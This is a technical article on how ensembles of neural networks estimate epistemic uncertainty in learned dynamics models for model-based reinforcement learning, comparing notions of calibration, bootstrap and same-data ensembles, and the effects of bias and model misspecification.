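# Deterministic ensembles for epistemic uncertainty in learned dynamics models, and how well they are calibrated

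## Learned dynamics models, kinds of uncertainty, and what calibration means

A learned dynamics model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a system's current state and an action and predicts the next state. Engineers fit it to recordings of the system at work and then use it to plan, which is called model-based reinforcement learning. The predictions tend to be good where recordings are plentiful and unreliable elsewhere, so practitioners often train several networks on different samples of the recordings and treat their disagreement as a confidence interval around the prediction. Calibration concerns whether that interval is the right size. Researchers in this field use the word for two different properties, so it matters which one they mean.

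The usual first example is a pole balanced on a cart. Gymnasium, a library of simulated control problems, includes a version called *Cart Pole*, in which the pole stands on a free hinge and the cart moves along a frictionless track. The state s consists of four numbers, which are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action a is a push of fixed force to the left or right. An attempt ends if the pole tips more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

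Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, write the next state s′ as

s′ = f(s, a) + ω,

where f is the true dynamics and ω is random noise that averages to zero. For a real cart, f is ordinary mechanics and ω might be jitter in the motor. The controller does not know f. It has a list of recorded transitions, each a triple (s, a, s′), and fitting a network to them is a regression problem with (s, a) as input and s′ as target. It differs from textbook regression in one respect, which Krause and Hübotter (2025), in the textbook chapter *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out: the inputs that turn up depend on how the controller has acted so far. A cart that has mostly kept its pole upright yields thousands of transitions near the vertical and almost none with the pole at 60 degrees.

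A common way to use the fitted model is model predictive control. At each step, a planning algorithm runs many candidate action sequences through the model, adds up each one's predicted reward over a fixed number of steps, and carries out the first action of the sequence with the highest total. It then observes the real state and plans again from there.

### Why planning finds a model's errors

A planner that picks the sequence with the best predicted score tends to pick one whose score the model overestimates. Suppose the pole is already falling, and none of the 1,000 sequences of pushes the planner tries would save it. If the model wrongly predicts a recovery for just one of them, the planner returns that one. An error that makes a sequence look worse than it is may cause the planner to miss a good option, but the planner acts on errors that make a sequence look better, and a more thorough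 search finds more of them. Krause and Hübotter warn that, for this reason, planning with a single fitted model often performs very poorly even when the model is very accurate.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives an example from a task in which a simulated robot arm had to move a cube. In the failed attempts, the model had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed it. Better search cannot correct that prediction, but retraining the model on the planner's failures, and then the planner on the corrected model, raised scores on the harder setting from 83.4 to 88.6 per cent with this model and from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent with a second one.

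*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in the opposite order from the true dynamics. It proves that, for systems with finitely many states and actions and any reasonably rich set of policies, every model that fails to reproduce the true ranking exactly is exploitable, unless the model or the true dynamics scores all policies the same. A reversal between two nearly equal policies also counts, so the harm in practice varies and can be small. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each, and found only small differences. It gives a short planning horizon and replanning at every step as likely reasons.

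A planner that could identify where its model might be wrong could avoid those places or go there to collect data. Measuring the error directly would require knowing f, so *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) uses an uncertainty estimate instead and cuts off simulated trajectories once the uncertainty passes a threshold. This works only if the estimate captures the right kind of uncertainty.

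### Noise and lack of data

If an engineer pushes the real cart twice in the same way from exactly the same state, the pole will end up in slightly different places. This randomness, which remains however much data the engineer collects, is called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about f itself that comes from limited data. If there are no recordings of the pole at 60 degrees, many functions fit the data equally well but predict different outcomes at that angle. A few hundred recordings there would remove most of the differences between their predictions. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the distinction.

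A controller that explores by visiting uncertain states should go where data are missing. If it confuses the two kinds of uncertainty, it can return forever to states where the noise is large and learn nothing, as Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*.

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites recent work that doubts whether the two kinds of uncertainty separate cleanly in large networks. Another source of error, which *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls model inadequacy, belongs to neither kind. If the chosen family of functions cannot represent f, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve, even the best member of the family is wrong, and more data will not help. Frauenknecht and colleagues set this aside by assuming that the model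 has enough capacity, which is often reasonable for a large network.

### What a network's own variance measures

The simplest network outputs a point, a single predicted next state, and training minimises the squared distance between prediction and outcome. It carries no information about uncertainty of either kind. A second design outputs a distribution, usually a mean μ and a variance v for each state dimension. Training then minimises, up to constants, the sum over all recorded transitions of

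(s′ − μ)² / v + log v.

The first term penalises a variance that is too small for the errors, and the second penalises one that is needlessly large. For a group of similar inputs, the loss is lowest when v equals their average squared error. The network therefore learns how far outcomes scatter around its predicted mean. Where that mean is about right, the scatter is the noise in the outcomes.

The loss sums only over recorded transitions. There are none at 60 degrees, so no term of the loss involves v there, and its value depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. This means v is not a general measure of doubt that is large wherever the network lacks data. Chua and colleagues found that the variance at unfamiliar states sometimes collapsed to zero and sometimes exploded, so they held v between the lowest and highest values it took on the training data. This stops the explosions,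 but v at 60 degrees then cannot exceed its highest value on the training data, so it still doesn't indicate that data are missing. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) makes the more abstract point that a learner that outputs one distribution has settled on one hypothesis about the system, so any uncertainty it expresses is purely aleatoric.

Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires more than one hypothesis about the dynamics. An easy way to get several is to fit multiple networks, each to a different sample of the data. If each network outputs only a point prediction, the collection is a deterministic ensemble. From here on, μ(s, a) is the mean of the networks' predictions and σ(s, a), the spread, is their standard deviation.

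### One step and many steps

A one-step prediction starts from a true state. To predict further ahead, the planner feeds each predicted state back into the model, so every later prediction starts from a state that is already slightly wrong.

Small errors add up quickly in the cart example. In the version that Chua and colleagues used, a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so looking one second ahead takes 50 predictions in a row. Suppose each prediction overestimates the pole's angular velocity by another half a degree per second, which would be hard to spot in a plot of one-step predictions. After 50 steps, the velocity is off by 25 degrees per second and the angle by about 12 degrees, which is how far the pole can lean from upright before an attempt fails in Gymnasium's version. Gravity, which this calculation leaves out, increases the error further because a pole that leans too far also falls faster.

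The error in the angle grew with the square of the number of steps, and so does a general bound from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. Let d be the largest total variation distance between the model's next-state distribution and the true one (the most by which the two can differ on the probability of any event), and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Over an effective horizon of h steps, the model cannot reverse the ranking of two policies by more than about d·h². If d is 0.001, the bound is 0.1 out of a possible total reward of 10 when h is 10, and 10 out of a possible 100 when h is 100. The bound is loose, so actual reversals may be far smaller.

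Curi and colleagues' planner applies the one-step uncertainty interval again at every simulated step, so the model needs to be calibrated only for one-step predictions, not for whole trajectories.

### Two properties called calibration

The first property comes from forecasting. Let X be an input, here a state and action, and let Y be the observed outcome, here one dimension of the next state. The model outputs a cumulative distribution F for Y, and F⁻¹(p) is the value below which it places a share p of the probability. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, call the model calibrated if

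P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

The interval between the 5 per cent and 95 per cent quantiles therefore holds 90 per cent of outcomes. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) applies the same formula to dynamics models, with the next state in place of Y. The term average calibration fits because the probability is averaged over the data distribution, inputs and outcomes together. Anyone with fresh data can check calibration by measuring coverage, the fraction of outcomes that fall inside an interval. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below a model's 95 per cent quantile, the model is miscalibrated at that level.

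The second property comes from the theory of exploration. Curi and colleagues call a model calibrated if there are multipliers β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β σ(s, a)

in every state dimension, for all states s, all actions a and all rounds of data collection jointly. In other words the true dynamics never leave the band of half-width βσ around the ensemble mean. The term for this here is containment, and the functions that stay inside the band everywhere form the uncertainty set. *Sample-efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (2025) assumes the same thing under the name "all-time well-calibrated". *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) describes the assumption as very common, and adds that without it a model's epistemic uncertainty does not provably guide exploration.

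The two definitions of calibration are very different. Average calibration concerns the observed outcome, including noise, and allows intervals to miss at the stated rate. Containment concerns the noise-free f and requires the band to contain it at every state, where δ is the probability that the data produce a band that fails at one or more states. Even if each interval holds with probability 99.9 per cent, two misses are expected over a 500-step attempt, because the four-dimensional cart state gives 2,000 intervals.

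A two-region example shows how a model can have the first property without the second. The example has no noise, so the outcome is f itself, and it considers only the pole's angular velocity. In every state, the model forecasts that all values within 1 degree per second of μ are equally likely, so its 90 per cent interval is μ ± 0.9. Of the recorded transitions, 90 per cent come from a nearly upright pole, where the model's errors are spread evenly between −0.9 and 0.9. The other 10 per cent come from wide swings, where the errors are spread evenly over the two strips from −1 to −0.9 and from 0.9 to 1. Together, the errors from both regions fill the range from −1 to 1 evenly, exactly as forecast, so average calibration holds for every p. Yet the 90 per cent interval contains the true dynamics at every upright state in the data and at none of the wide swings.

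Widening the interval to μ ± 1 would fix this case, but it would not help with a pole that hangs straight down if the recordings contain no such state. The error there could be 50 degrees per second without affecting average calibration, because the region has probability zero under the data. A planner searching for high predicted reward may well choose actions that lead there.

The difference matters because the literature sometimes cites a result about one property to support a claim about the other. Curi and colleagues note that neural networks are not calibrated in general, but say that recalibration, which adjusts the model's predicted uncertainty using held-out outcomes, can make them satisfy containment. For this they cite Kuleshov and colleagues, whose guarantee is about average calibration. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) cite the same work when they discuss calibrated neural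 networks in their paper on *SOMBRL*, a more recent exploration method.

A forecast can be calibrated on average without being useful. Kuleshov and colleagues observe that a model is calibrated if it ignores its input and always predicts the distribution of all next states in the data, since 90 per cent of outcomes fall inside the central 90 per cent of their own distribution. This model is useless for planning the cart's movements because it predicts the same distribution for a push to the left and a push to the right, so the forecasts give no basis for choosing between them. The forecasts lack sharpness, meaning they are not narrow enough. Kuleshov and colleagues measure sharpness as the average variance of the predicted distributions, where lower is sharper.

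Malik and colleagues argue that calibration is much more important than sharpness for planning, partly because a calibrated model gets expected rewards right on average. This argument is incomplete, because the forecast that ignores its input also gets them right on average, and an average over all actions does not help a planner compare them. Containment can also hold without being useful. If the spread is nowhere zero and the error is bounded relative to it, a large enough β makes the band contain the true dynamics, but it then also contains nearly every other function, including physically impossible dynamics.

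## How a deterministic ensemble produces a one-step confidence interval

The band μ ± βσ requires only several point predictions for the same state and action. These can come from training the same kind of network several times with some randomness in each run. What σ measures depends on the source of that randomness, and researchers disagree about which source an ensemble needs.

### Training the members

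Suppose an engineer has recorded N transitions of the cart and wants an ensemble of B networks, called its members. B is often five. Chua and colleagues found five sufficient in all their experiments, and Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend it as a default in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. The construction goes as follows.

1. For each member, draw N transitions at random from the recordings, putting each one back before the next draw.
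2. Give each network its own random starting weights.
3. Train each network on its own sample to minimise the average squared distance between the recorded next state s′ and the network's prediction f_b(s, a), where b runs from 1 to B.
4. Feed the state and action of interest to all B networks.
5. In each state dimension separately, compute the mean and the spread of the predictions,

μ = (1/B) Σ f_b and σ = √[ Σ (f_b − μ)² / (B − 1) ],

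and take the interval from μ − βσ to μ + βσ.

In practice the network usually outputs the change in state, and the engineer adds the current state to get the predicted next state. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, explain that the network then doesn't have to memorise its input, which matters most when the change is small. The change is small for a cart with steps of 0.02 seconds, for example. Predicting the change has no direct effect on σ, because adding the current state to every member's output shifts all the predictions by the same amount.

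Efron introduced the bootstrap, which resamples a dataset with replacement, in 1979 to estimate how much a statistic would vary if the data were collected again. *A Variational View on Bootstrap Ensembles as Bayesian Inference* (2020) describes how Heskes later applied it to neural networks by training each member of an ensemble on its own resampled dataset. When N transitions are drawn with replacement from a dataset of N, the chance of missing a particular one is (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1/e, or about 37 per cent, as N grows. Each member therefore trains on about 63 per cent of the distinct transitions, or about 6,320 out of 10,000, with some repeated.

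This is one reason the members' predictions differ most where data are scarce. If the recordings include only a single transition with the pole at 60 degrees, each member's training sample has a 37 per cent chance of omitting it, and a member trained without it has to extrapolate. With five such transitions, the chance of omitting them all falls below 1 per cent. Near the vertical, where there are thousands, leaving out a third of them hardly changes the fit.

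The dataset in model-based reinforcement learning keeps growing, so N is not known in advance. Curi and colleagues therefore approximate the ordinary bootstrap by drawing the number of copies of each transition in each member's dataset from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. The number is 0 with probability 37 per cent, 1 with probability 37 per cent, 2 with probability 18 per cent, and higher with probability 8 per cent. In the ordinary bootstrap, the number of copies follows a binomial distribution with N tries and success probability 1/N, which approaches this Poisson distribution as N grows. *Efficient Online Bootstrapping for Large Scale Learning* (2013) uses the number as a training weight instead of making copies, so a learner can process each example as it arrives and then discard it.

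Unlike in the ordinary bootstrap, a member's dataset does not always have exactly N entries. Its size is a Poisson variable with mean N, but the two methods are equivalent for large samples (*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale*, 2015). For 10,000 transitions, the size typically varies by about 100, or 1 per cent.

### From five predictions to an interval

Suppose five members predict the pole's angular velocity after a push as 1.02, 0.98, 1.05, 0.99 and 1.01 radians per second. Their mean is 1.01. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.0030. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives σ = 0.027. With β = 2, the interval runs from about 0.955 to 1.065.

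If the true value is 1.10, the interval does not contain it. Including it would require a multiplier of at least 3.3, but one could not tell this from the five predictions. They lie within 0.07 of each other, and all are at least 0.05 too low.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divide the sum of squared deviations by B instead of B − 1, which would give a spread of 0.024 here and an interval about a tenth narrower. The same β can therefore give intervals of different widths in different implementations. σ is also imprecise because it is computed from only five predictions. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, σ typically varies by about a third from one set of five networks to the next.

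Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, allow for the imprecision by taking the multiplier from Student's t distribution. For five members and a 95 per cent interval, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. With σ = 0.027, this moves the upper end of the example's interval to 1.086, so the interval still excludes 1.10. Other researchers do not derive β from a coverage level. Curi and colleagues describe it as a parameter that, in practice, trades off exploration against exploitation.

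### What independent data would give

In one idealised case, the probability that an ensemble's predictions enclose the true value follows from a short calculation. Suppose each member has its own independent recordings, and its prediction at (s, a) is equally likely to be too high or too low. The true value then lies outside the range of the predictions only if all B members err on the same side. The probability that all are too high is (1/2)^B, and the probability that all are too low is the same, so

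P(the true value lies between the lowest and highest prediction) = 1 − 2 · (1/2)^B = 1 − 2^(1−B).

This is 50 per cent for two members, 75 per cent for three, and 93.75 per cent for five. In the example, all five predictions were too low, which would happen one time in 32 under these assumptions.

Kuchibhotla, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2021), in *The HulC*, use this argument to build a general method for confidence intervals that requires no estimate of the variance and no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Coverage of 1 − α requires at least log₂(2/α) estimates, a rule that *Focused median bias reduction* (2026) restates. An ensemble would need six members for 95 per cent coverage and eight for 99 per cent.

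The band μ ± 2σ (β = 2) always covers the whole range of the five predictions, because no number in a set of five lies more than 1.79 sample standard deviations from the mean. Under the assumptions above, the band would therefore contain the true value with a probability of at least 93.75 per cent. If the errors were also normally distributed with equal variance, the probability would be about 98.9 per cent.

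These probabilities apply to one state dimension at one state and action. If each interval has a 93.75 per cent chance of containing the true value, about 125 of the 2,000 intervals in a 500-step attempt would miss it, so even the idealised ensemble falls far short of containment.

Real ensembles do not meet the assumptions. To make the estimates independent, Kuchibhotla and colleagues use a separate part of the data for each one. With 10,000 transitions and five members, each network would get 2,000 transitions instead of the 6,320 distinct ones it gets from the bootstrap. Less data usually makes a network less accurate, so the range would tend to be wider.

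The bootstrap gives each member more data, but its samples all come from one dataset. On average, 63 per cent of the distinct transitions in one member's sample also appear in any other member's. If noise in the recordings near (s, a) makes the pole look slower than it is, every member will tend to predict too low a velocity, because they all train on transitions from those recordings. Resampling shows how the fit varies around the fit to the full dataset, which may itself differ from f.

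Training the members on separate datasets would not correct an error that the training method itself produces. Kuchibhotla and colleagues' formula also covers this case. If each of five independent members has an 80 per cent chance of predicting too low, the probability that their range contains the true value is 1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵, or about 67 per cent.

### Whether resampling is necessary

Many ensembles don't use the resampling. Kurutach and colleagues train all their networks on the same data, so the members differ only in their starting weights and the order in which they process the transitions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues do the same. They found that this randomness was enough for good performance and that resampling made it worse.

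Their explanation is that resampling suits learners that always produce the same fit from the same data. Neural networks have many local optima, so different starting weights already lead to different functions, and withholding 37 per cent of the transitions from each member mainly makes it less accurate. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) also warns that a resampled ensemble can turn out worse than a single network trained on all the data. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that training from different random starting weights produces more varied functions than popular methods that sample around a single trained network.

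This is good evidence about the quality of the predictions, but it doesn't settle whether σ is the right size. Sluijterman and colleagues argue that a same-data ensemble leaves out part of the uncertainty. They write the prediction of member b as

f_b = f + e_data + e_b,

where e_data is the error that noise in the shared recordings causes and e_b is the error from that member's random training. Every member has the same e_data, so it disappears when the members' mean is subtracted, and σ reflects only e_b. Straight-line regression is an extreme case. Least squares always gives the same line for the same data, so an ensemble of such fits would have a spread of zero no matter how wrong the line was.

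*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) measured how much epistemic uncertainty an ensemble misses when all its networks train on the same data. Jain and Bates created ten resampled versions of a dataset, trained ten networks on each, and divided the total epistemic uncertainty into a part from resampling and a part from randomness in training. For ImageNet, a large image collection, they used four versions and four networks on each. They gave each example a random weight instead of dropping some, so every network still saw all the data.

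On four classification tasks, the part of the uncertainty from resampling was on average between 0.21 and 0.55 times as large as the part from random training. The highest ratio came from a dataset of only 900 skin lesion images. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work well because they capture the larger part of the uncertainty, and cite a similar finding for regression by Jiménez and colleagues.

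However, the interval is centred on the mean of the members, and averaging reduces only one of the two errors. If V_data and V_train are the variances of e_data and e_b, Sluijterman and colleagues' model gives

variance of μ = V_data + V_train / B.

If V_train = 1 and V_data = 0.5, a ratio near the upper end of Jain and Bates's results, the variance of μ with five members is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. More than two thirds of that comes from the data, so the same-data ensemble leaves out the main source of error in the mean, even though the data account for the smaller part of the variance of a single network.

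That does not necessarily make the interval too narrow. A same-data σ² estimates V_train, which is 1 in this example, more than the 0.7. With five members, σ becomes smaller than the typical error of μ only when V_data exceeds 0.8 times V_train. None of Jain and Bates's four averages reached this level. The comparison is only a rough guide, because they measured uncertainty about class labels with an information-theoretic quantity rather than a variance. The comparison also leaves out any bias that all the networks share.

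Sluijterman and colleagues propose a way to estimate V_data without giving up any training data. They save a copy of each network late in its training and repeat the last part of training with simulated outcomes, drawn from the network's own predicted mean and variance. The difference between the two versions of the network shows how sensitive the fit is to noise. They prove that the resulting interval has at least its stated coverage at any input, provided that both errors are normally distributed around zero, which excludes bias. The method requires networks that predict a variance, so it does not apply directly to a deterministic ensemble.

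Whether to resample the training data for a dynamics model depends partly on how noisy the system is. Sluijterman and colleagues treat the inputs as fixed, so their e_data comes only from noise in the outcomes and vanishes in a noise-free simulation. Kurutach and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics. So do Arcieri, Wölfle and Chatzi (2021) in *Which Model to Trust*, who build a deterministic ensemble of five networks without resampling. The case for resampling is weaker under this assumption than it would be for a real cart with a jittery motor. However, Arcieri and colleagues mention that networks trained on the same data may converge to similar parameters, which would make the spread small even where the data constrain f only weakly.

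### Noisy systems and probabilistic ensembles

A deterministic ensemble does not estimate the noise ω. In Sluijterman and colleagues' terms, the band μ ± βσ is a confidence interval, meant to contain f(s, a), rather than a prediction interval, meant to contain a new observation s′. Noise affects the band only by making the members' fits differ. This effect shrinks as data accumulate, but the scatter of new observations does not.

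Suppose the noise in the cart example has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the mean prediction of 1.01 is exactly right. The interval from 0.955 to 1.065 then contains f, but only about 42 per cent of observed next states fall inside it. An engineer who checked the interval against those states would conclude that it was far too narrow, although it contains the true dynamics. This problem does not arise in a noise-free simulation, where the observed next state is f itself.

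A probabilistic ensemble adds the missing estimate, because each member outputs a variance v_b as well as a mean m_b. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat the members' distributions as an equally weighted mixture and replace it with a single normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. The mean is the average of the m_b, and the variance is

total variance = (1/B) Σ v_b + (1/B) Σ (m_b − μ)².

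The average of the members' variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their means estimates the epistemic uncertainty. If the five members in the example each predict a variance of 0.01, the total variance is 0.01 + 0.0006 = 0.0106, and the interval two standard deviations either side of the mean runs from about 0.80 to 1.22. This interval includes 1.10 only because the noise variance widens it, as the members' means are still just as far from 1.10.

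Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call the spread of networks trained on squared error a common heuristic and consider it inferior to a learned variance. They illustrate this with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. The spread does worse partly because it leaves out the noise, so it cannot describe how noisy outcomes scatter. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence against using σ as a confidence interval for f than against using it to predict outcomes.

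With a probabilistic ensemble, an engineer must choose which variance to use for the band. The band is meant to contain f, so σ should come from the differences between the members' means. Curi and colleagues use the variance of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' combined distribution in their experiments. Taken literally, this variance includes the noise term, so σ would not shrink to zero even with unlimited data. The resulting band is wider and more likely to contain f, but it no longer shows where more data would help.

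Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, use another measure of disagreement. They compute a divergence between the predicted distributions of each pair of members, then average over all pairs. For two members that predict the same variance v in one dimension, the divergence equals the squared difference between their means divided by 8v. A given difference between means therefore produces a smaller divergence where the system is noisier. The measure is useful for deciding when to stop trusting the model, but it is not in the units of the state, so it cannot directly serve as the half-width of an interval.

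Researchers were using both deterministic and probabilistic ensembles for dynamics models by 2018. Kurutach and colleagues used a deterministic ensemble that year, while Chua and colleagues compared the two designs and built their method on probabilistic networks with resampled data. Curi and colleagues tried both on a pendulum task and used probabilistic ensembles for their larger experiments. The probabilistic design is still current. For example, *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) follows Chua and colleagues in using a bootstrap ensemble of probabilistic networks. The choice of design has a limited effect on the interval around f, because the epistemic part of a probabilistic ensemble's variance is still the spread of a handful of point predictions.

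## Why an ensemble's spread is generally miscalibrated

An ensemble's spread measures how far apart its members are, but the interval around their mean has to reflect how far that mean is from f. These two distances match only under special conditions.

### Error and spread in one calculation

Take one state and action, and imagine collecting new data and retraining the ensemble many times. The members share a bias b, which is their average error over all these repetitions. The rest of each member's error averages to zero and has variance v, and it has correlation ρ with the same part of any other member's error. For B members,

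expected squared error of the mean = b² + v(1 + (B − 1)ρ) / B,

expected squared spread = v(1 − ρ).

The second formula follows from splitting the variable part of each member's error in two, much as Sluijterman and colleagues do. One part, with variance ρv, is common to all members, and the other, with variance (1 − ρ)v, is specific to each member. Only the member-specific part affects σ, because the bias and the common part shift every prediction by the same amount.

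The table gives results for five members with v = 1. Its last column also assumes that the variable part of the errors is normally distributed.

| ρ | b² | Squared error of the mean | Squared spread | Ratio | Chance that μ ± 2σ contains f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 98.9% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 62% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.84 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 41% |

With independent, unbiased members, the typical error of the mean is 0.45 times the spread, so the interval is wider than it needs to be. With ρ = 0.8, the typical error is twice the spread, and adding the bias raises it to three times the spread. More members would hardly help. Even without the bias, an unlimited number would only lower the ratio of squared error to squared spread from 4.2 to 4.0.

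Without bias, error and spread match when ρ = (B − 1)/(2B − 1), which is 0.44 for five members. In an ensemble trained on one shared dataset, ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the data, so for five members this condition is equivalent to V_data = 0.8 V_train.

The values of b, v and ρ also change with the state and action. If the first row of the table described an upright pole and the last row a wide swing, the multiplier β that matches the typical error would be 0.45 for the upright pole and 3.0 for the wide swing. No single β would give both intervals the right size.

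### Shared data, training and parameters

Overlapping data make the members' errors correlated, but this alone need not make the interval much too narrow. Suppose that training adds no randomness and that the bootstrap works ideally, so resampling changes the predictions exactly as much as new data would. Each member's error then has two parts of equal variance, one from the original recordings, which all members share, and one from resampling. This gives ρ = 0.5 and, for five members, a ratio of 1.2.

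A bootstrapped ensemble can still underestimate how much predictions vary across datasets and training runs. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) drew 20 datasets from a synthetic curve and trained ten networks on each, so the variance of the predictions reflected both new data and randomness in training. An ensemble of ten networks trained on a single dataset captured only the variance from training. Bootstrapped ensembles also underestimated the total, which Jiménez and colleagues attribute to the finite dataset, since resampling cannot add information missing from the original data.

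Jain and Bates prove that a bootstrap estimate of epistemic uncertainty becomes correct as the amount of data grows. Their proof assumes that the model class contains the true distribution and that the data identify the parameters, but they concede that both assumptions look tenuous for deep networks. Their measurements still help in interpreting the table. The highest ratio they found between the data part and the training part was 0.55, which corresponds roughly to ρ = 0.35, well below 0.8. If dynamics models behave similarly, a same-data interval that is far too narrow is probably due more to bias than to the shared data.

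Bias arises because the members usually have the same architecture and training procedure. Jiménez and colleagues divide it into approximation error, the gap between f and the best function in the model class, and estimation bias, which remains even if the class contains f. Estimation bias comes from training on finite data with regularisation, meaning any technique that steers training towards simpler functions. They consider estimation bias more important for neural networks, which can approximate almost any function if they are large enough.

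Their synthetic curve shows the effect on its left side, where it oscillates quickly and has almost no noise. Regularisation kept the networks from learning the oscillations, but the networks agreed with each other, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low. Each network also predicted a noise variance, which was too high because it included the squared bias. A deterministic ensemble doesn't estimate noise, so none of its outputs would reveal the bias.

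A similar error could occur with a real cart whose track ends in a bumper. The cart's velocity reverses almost instantly on impact, and networks that favour smooth functions would smooth out this jump. Just before the bumper, they would all tend to predict that the cart keeps going, no matter how many networks the engineer trained.

Some ensembles save computation by sharing their lower layers, called a trunk, and giving each member only its own output layers, called a head. Suppose the trunk produces nearly the same internal values for a pole at 60 degrees as for one at 20 degrees. Each head then gives nearly the same output for both states, so the spread across heads is about the same at 60 degrees as at 20. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, notes that such members can disagree only about information the trunk carries. Singh also found that errors were larger than the spread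 implied, even for one-step predictions of a four-legged robot.

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, prove that heads on a shared trunk are statistically independent if the network is infinitely wide. They describe this as an artefact of the limit, in which the hidden layers do not learn features. An ordinary network's trunk does learn features, and may discard distinctions that the training data did not require, so the theorem gives little reason to expect independent heads in practice.

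### Parameter uncertainty and model inadequacy

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about which function in the model class fits best, and it shrinks with more data. Model inadequacy is the gap between that best function and f, which more data does not shrink. The spread can reflect only parameter uncertainty, because it measures how much functions from the class differ from each other, not their distance from f.

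An ensemble's error can be much larger than its spread, as happens when straight lines are fitted to bootstrap samples from f(x) = x². Suppose the inputs are evenly distributed between 0 and 1 and there is no noise. The best line is x − 1/6, which predicts 0.333 at x = 0.5, where the true value is 0.25. With 100 data points, the fitted lines vary at x = 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.0075, so the error is about 11 times the spread. With 10,000 points, the interval is worse because the standard deviation falls to about 0.00075 while the error stays nearly the same, at about 112 times the spread.

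*Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (Swinburne and Perez, 2024) analyses this problem for models that imitate quantum-chemical calculations. These calculations have almost no noise, and the models have far fewer parameters than data points. The parameter uncertainty from ordinary Bayesian regression then shrinks towards zero while the model's error remains. A dynamics model fitted to a noise-free simulator also has nearly deterministic targets, but a large network has many more parameters and is less likely to be too simple to fit them.

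Swinburne and Perez propose a remedy for linear models. For each data point, they find the parameters that best fit the whole dataset while reproducing that point exactly. They then spread the parameter distribution over all these fits, so that the range of predictions covers every training point. This takes about twice as long as Bayesian regression. With this method, the straight-line model's interval includes the curve at the recorded inputs, but it may miss the curve at inputs far from them.

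Even a slightly wrong model can produce intervals that miss the truth far more often than they should. *ParetoEnsembles.jl* (2026) gives an example from blood clotting, in which an ensemble of parameter settings for a slightly wrong model had mean predictions within 4 to 6 per cent of the true trajectories, but the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals contained the truth at only 31 to 48 per cent of time points.

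The choice of training data can help expose an inadequate model. *Empirical quantification of predictive uncertainty due to model discrepancy* (2023), a study of ion channels in cell membranes, points out that a wrong model fitted to different experiments can give very different predictions for a new one, even if each fit describes its own experiment well. An engineer could apply this to the cart by training some ensemble members on slow movements and others on fast ones. Bootstrap samples tend to hide this kind of disagreement because they all contain roughly the same mixture of movements.

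A wrong model can produce Bayesian intervals that cover either too much or too little, according to a theorem by Kleijn and van der Vaart cited in *DEUP* (2021). *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues, 2021) also describes the epistemic uncertainty from a misspecified model as unreliable.

When Frauenknecht and colleagues combine the ensemble members' predictions, they assume that the ensemble is unbiased (b = 0 in the formula) wherever its uncertainty is low enough to trust it. This is plausible for a large network with plenty of data, but it needs separate evidence, because b can be large even when the members agree.

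### Few members and unfamiliar states

With few members, σ is also imprecise. Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, the squared spread of B members follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. At any one state and action, a five-member ensemble therefore has a 9 per cent chance of giving a σ less than half that of an ensemble with infinitely many members. With ten members, the chance is about 1 per cent.

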